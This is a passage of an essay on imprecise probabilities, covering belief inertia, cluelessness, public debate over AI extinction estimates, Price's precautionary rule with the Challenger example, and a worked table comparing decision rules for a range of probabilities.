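(s + a) ÷ (n + a + b)

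Here a and b describe the starting assumption, as though the person had already seen a heads and b tails. Laplace's rule sets both to 1. After 100 heads in a row, it gives a 99 percent chance of another head. But someone who started with a at 1 and b at 1,000,000 would put the chance at about 0.01 percent after seeing the same 100 heads.

A completely ignorant person seems to have no grounds for excluding either assumption, or even more extreme ones. If their committee includes a member for every positive value of a and b, some members' estimates will always be close to 0 and others close to 1, so the range stays at 0 to 1 even after a million heads.

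The natural reply is to limit the committee to members for whom a and b add up to 2. Before any tosses, the range for heads is still 0 to 1, because a can be anywhere between 0 and 2. After 100 heads in a row, the range is 100/102 to 102/102, or about 0.98 to 1. So a person can start with the full range and still learn quickly. Bradley argues that belief inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences, and that some of them combine learning with insensitivity to irrelevant descriptions better than ordinary probabilities do.

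This reply works, but it requires the person to choose a limit. If a and b add up to 1,000,000 instead, then after 100 heads the range still runs from 0.01 percent to 100 percent. Someone who adopted ranges to avoid going beyond their evidence now needs a reason to prefer 2 to 1,000,000, but has no evidence about the coin to base it on.

Moss (2021) proposes a different solution in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*. Philosophers usually apply rules of rationality to each member of the committee separately, but Moss points out that some rules might apply to the committee as a whole. A combination of members could then be unreasonable even if each member was reasonable.

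If the problem remains, it could be worse for people who can't list the possible outcomes in advance. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that a person's beliefs could depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after they got the evidence. For example, someone who thought of a danger early might start with a probability range of 0 to 1 and never narrow it, while someone who first heard of the danger after seeing the same evidence might give it a narrow range straight away. Xu finds this hard to accept because both people know the same things.

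Belief inertia is mainly a problem for people who claim to be completely ignorant. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction this century is between 1 and 40 percent can learn from evidence in the normal way. Evidence that halves the odds would change their range to about 0.5 to 25 percent.

### Cluelessness about the long-run future

A person who has a range of estimates for how the future will go may still not know whether a particular action would make it better or worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem, which she calls simple and complex cluelessness.

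Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay could change which people meet and so which children are born, and one of those children's descendants might become a tyrant. But not helping is just as likely to lead to a tyrant, and every other story about the distant effects of helping has an equally plausible counterpart for not helping. This is called *simple cluelessness*. Because of this symmetry, the unforeseeable effects cancel out on average, and the person can decide based on the effects they can foresee.

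*Complex cluelessness* arises when people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and can't tell how to weigh them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whose argument DiGiovanni summarises, compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets might increase population growth, which could strain natural resources and reduce the number of wild animals, but could also speed up innovation and economic growth. Each of these changes might affect civilisation's chances of survival. The reasons on the two sides aren't symmetric, so they don't necessarily cancel.

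With ranges, the usual rule is to prefer one action to another only if it has a better average result according to every member of the committee. Mogensen argues that under this rule, a person who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may have no reason to prefer either charity, because some reasonable ways of weighing the long-run effects favour bednets and others favour wishes.

DiGiovanni makes the same point about a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety researchers and governments more time. But it might come too early to be useful, or only the more careful developers might obey it, which would help the others catch up. In DiGiovanni's example, someone gives some weight to a public letter in favour of a pause with nearly 34,000 signatures, and later finds that it has 40,000. If their credence that a pause would reduce the risk was exactly 50 percent, they would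 now have to lean toward a pause. If it was a range of 40 to 70 percent, it might move only to 41 to 71 percent, and they would still have no view.

One objection to giving a range is that everybody has a best guess, which they would give if forced. DiGiovanni agrees that a person might have to name a number under pressure, but doesn't think the number would describe their beliefs better than the range did. Another objection is that skilled forecasters who give exact numbers on difficult political questions do much better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that giving a range isn't the same as picking an exact number at random, and that there is no direct evidence that these forecasters are good at predicting the far future. I find the second part more convincing, since on political questions a forecaster who answered only "between 20 and 80 percent" would probably be leaving out useful information.

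Critics also say that a view must be wrong if it leaves us unable to choose between charities. DiGiovanni answers that the problem comes from trying to account for effects over millions of years. A person with the same kind of ranges can still judge that using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly into the road, because every reasonable probability favours the pavement. When ranges don't settle a choice, people can use other moral reasons, such as a duty to help end a present atrocity.

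Someone can be clueless about the effects of their actions without being ignorant about outcomes. For example, they could be 90 percent confident that humanity will survive this century and still have no idea whether a particular donation makes survival more or less likely. Similarly, unforeseeable effects that cancel out don't favour one action over another, but this doesn't mean that the future has an even chance of being good.

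### Numbers in public debate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Such an event has no good reference class, and no accepted theory lets us calculate its probability. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate this risk.

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, defends giving numbers even for events with no past frequency. He argues that people who refuse to give a number still have to say how likely they think something is, and end up with phrases such as "a little likely, but not super likely", which are less informative than "20 percent". He also thinks a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence is behind it, because the speaker can explain that separately.

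Both sides can be right, because a number may be good enough for a conversation but a poor basis for a law. Forecasters can reduce the risk of misleading people by also saying how much they expect the number to change. A politician could then distinguish a 50 percent estimate by someone who has tested a coin for years from the same estimate by someone who has just drawn a coin from the jar of biased coins.

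Defenders of single numbers often reply by proposing a bet. In the 2026 dispute over counting arguments, one defender asked a critic to imagine winning a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and paying one cent if it does. Almost anybody would accept, but this shows only that they put the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. To find an exact credence, one would have to change the stakes until the person was indifferent, and someone whose credence is a range will be undecided at many different stakes.

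### Acting on a wide range

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason not to base a policy on one particular estimate. It doesn't justify acting as though the risk were zero, because zero is also an estimate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price points out that people who manage risks usually have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

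Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The day before, engineers had warned for hours that freezing weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Their managers first recommended a delay, then gave way to pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody needed to know which figure was right to see that a delay was sensible, since it would have done very little harm compared with the loss of seven lives.

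A person can reason exactly with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent. A person whose range is 1 to 40 percent should buy it, because every probability in that range is above 0.1 percent. If the range is 0.01 to 40 percent, the precaution is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so the person can't conclude that it is a waste of money.

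Price infers that people who want to dismiss a risk have a heavier burden of proof than people who want it taken seriously. Hospitals work this way with suspected heart attacks, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real one. Price acknowledges the worry that such a rule could forbid almost anything if someone described a bad enough disaster, and says people have to rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible. Precautions can also be dangerous. If a pause in AI development might lead to a catastrophe, the rule applies to that warning too. Price's rule is therefore a better guide to which risks deserve investigation than to what to do about them.

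When the numbers in a range disagree, the decision depends on which rule a person follows. Suppose releasing a new technology would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it causes a disaster, while waiting would bring a gain of 2 for certain. If the chance of disaster is p, releasing it is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is better than waiting only if p is below about 7.3 percent. The table shows what people would choose if their range for p were 1 to 30 percent.

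| Rule | Value of releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action by the worst number in the range | −23 | Wait |
| Maximise expected value, with a best guess of 5% | 4.5 | Release |
| Maximise expected value at the middle of the range, 15.5% | −7.05 | Wait |
| Prefer an action only if it is better at every number | −23 to 8.9 | Either is allowed |

People who maximise expected value have to pick a single number, and here a best guess of 5 percent and the range's midpoint lead to opposite decisions. People who follow the worst-case rule don't have to pick one, but their decision depends entirely on the top of the range. If the range were 1 to 5 percent, they would release the technology, so they have to justify the 30 percent as carefully as anyone else has to justify a best guess.

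The worst-case rule also favours waiting only because waiting is safe in this example. If somebody else might release the technology first, waiting could end in the same disaster. A person who is completely ignorant about both options would give disaster a probability range of 0 to 1 under each. The worst result would then be a loss of 100 either way, and the rule would give them no reason to prefer one option to the other.
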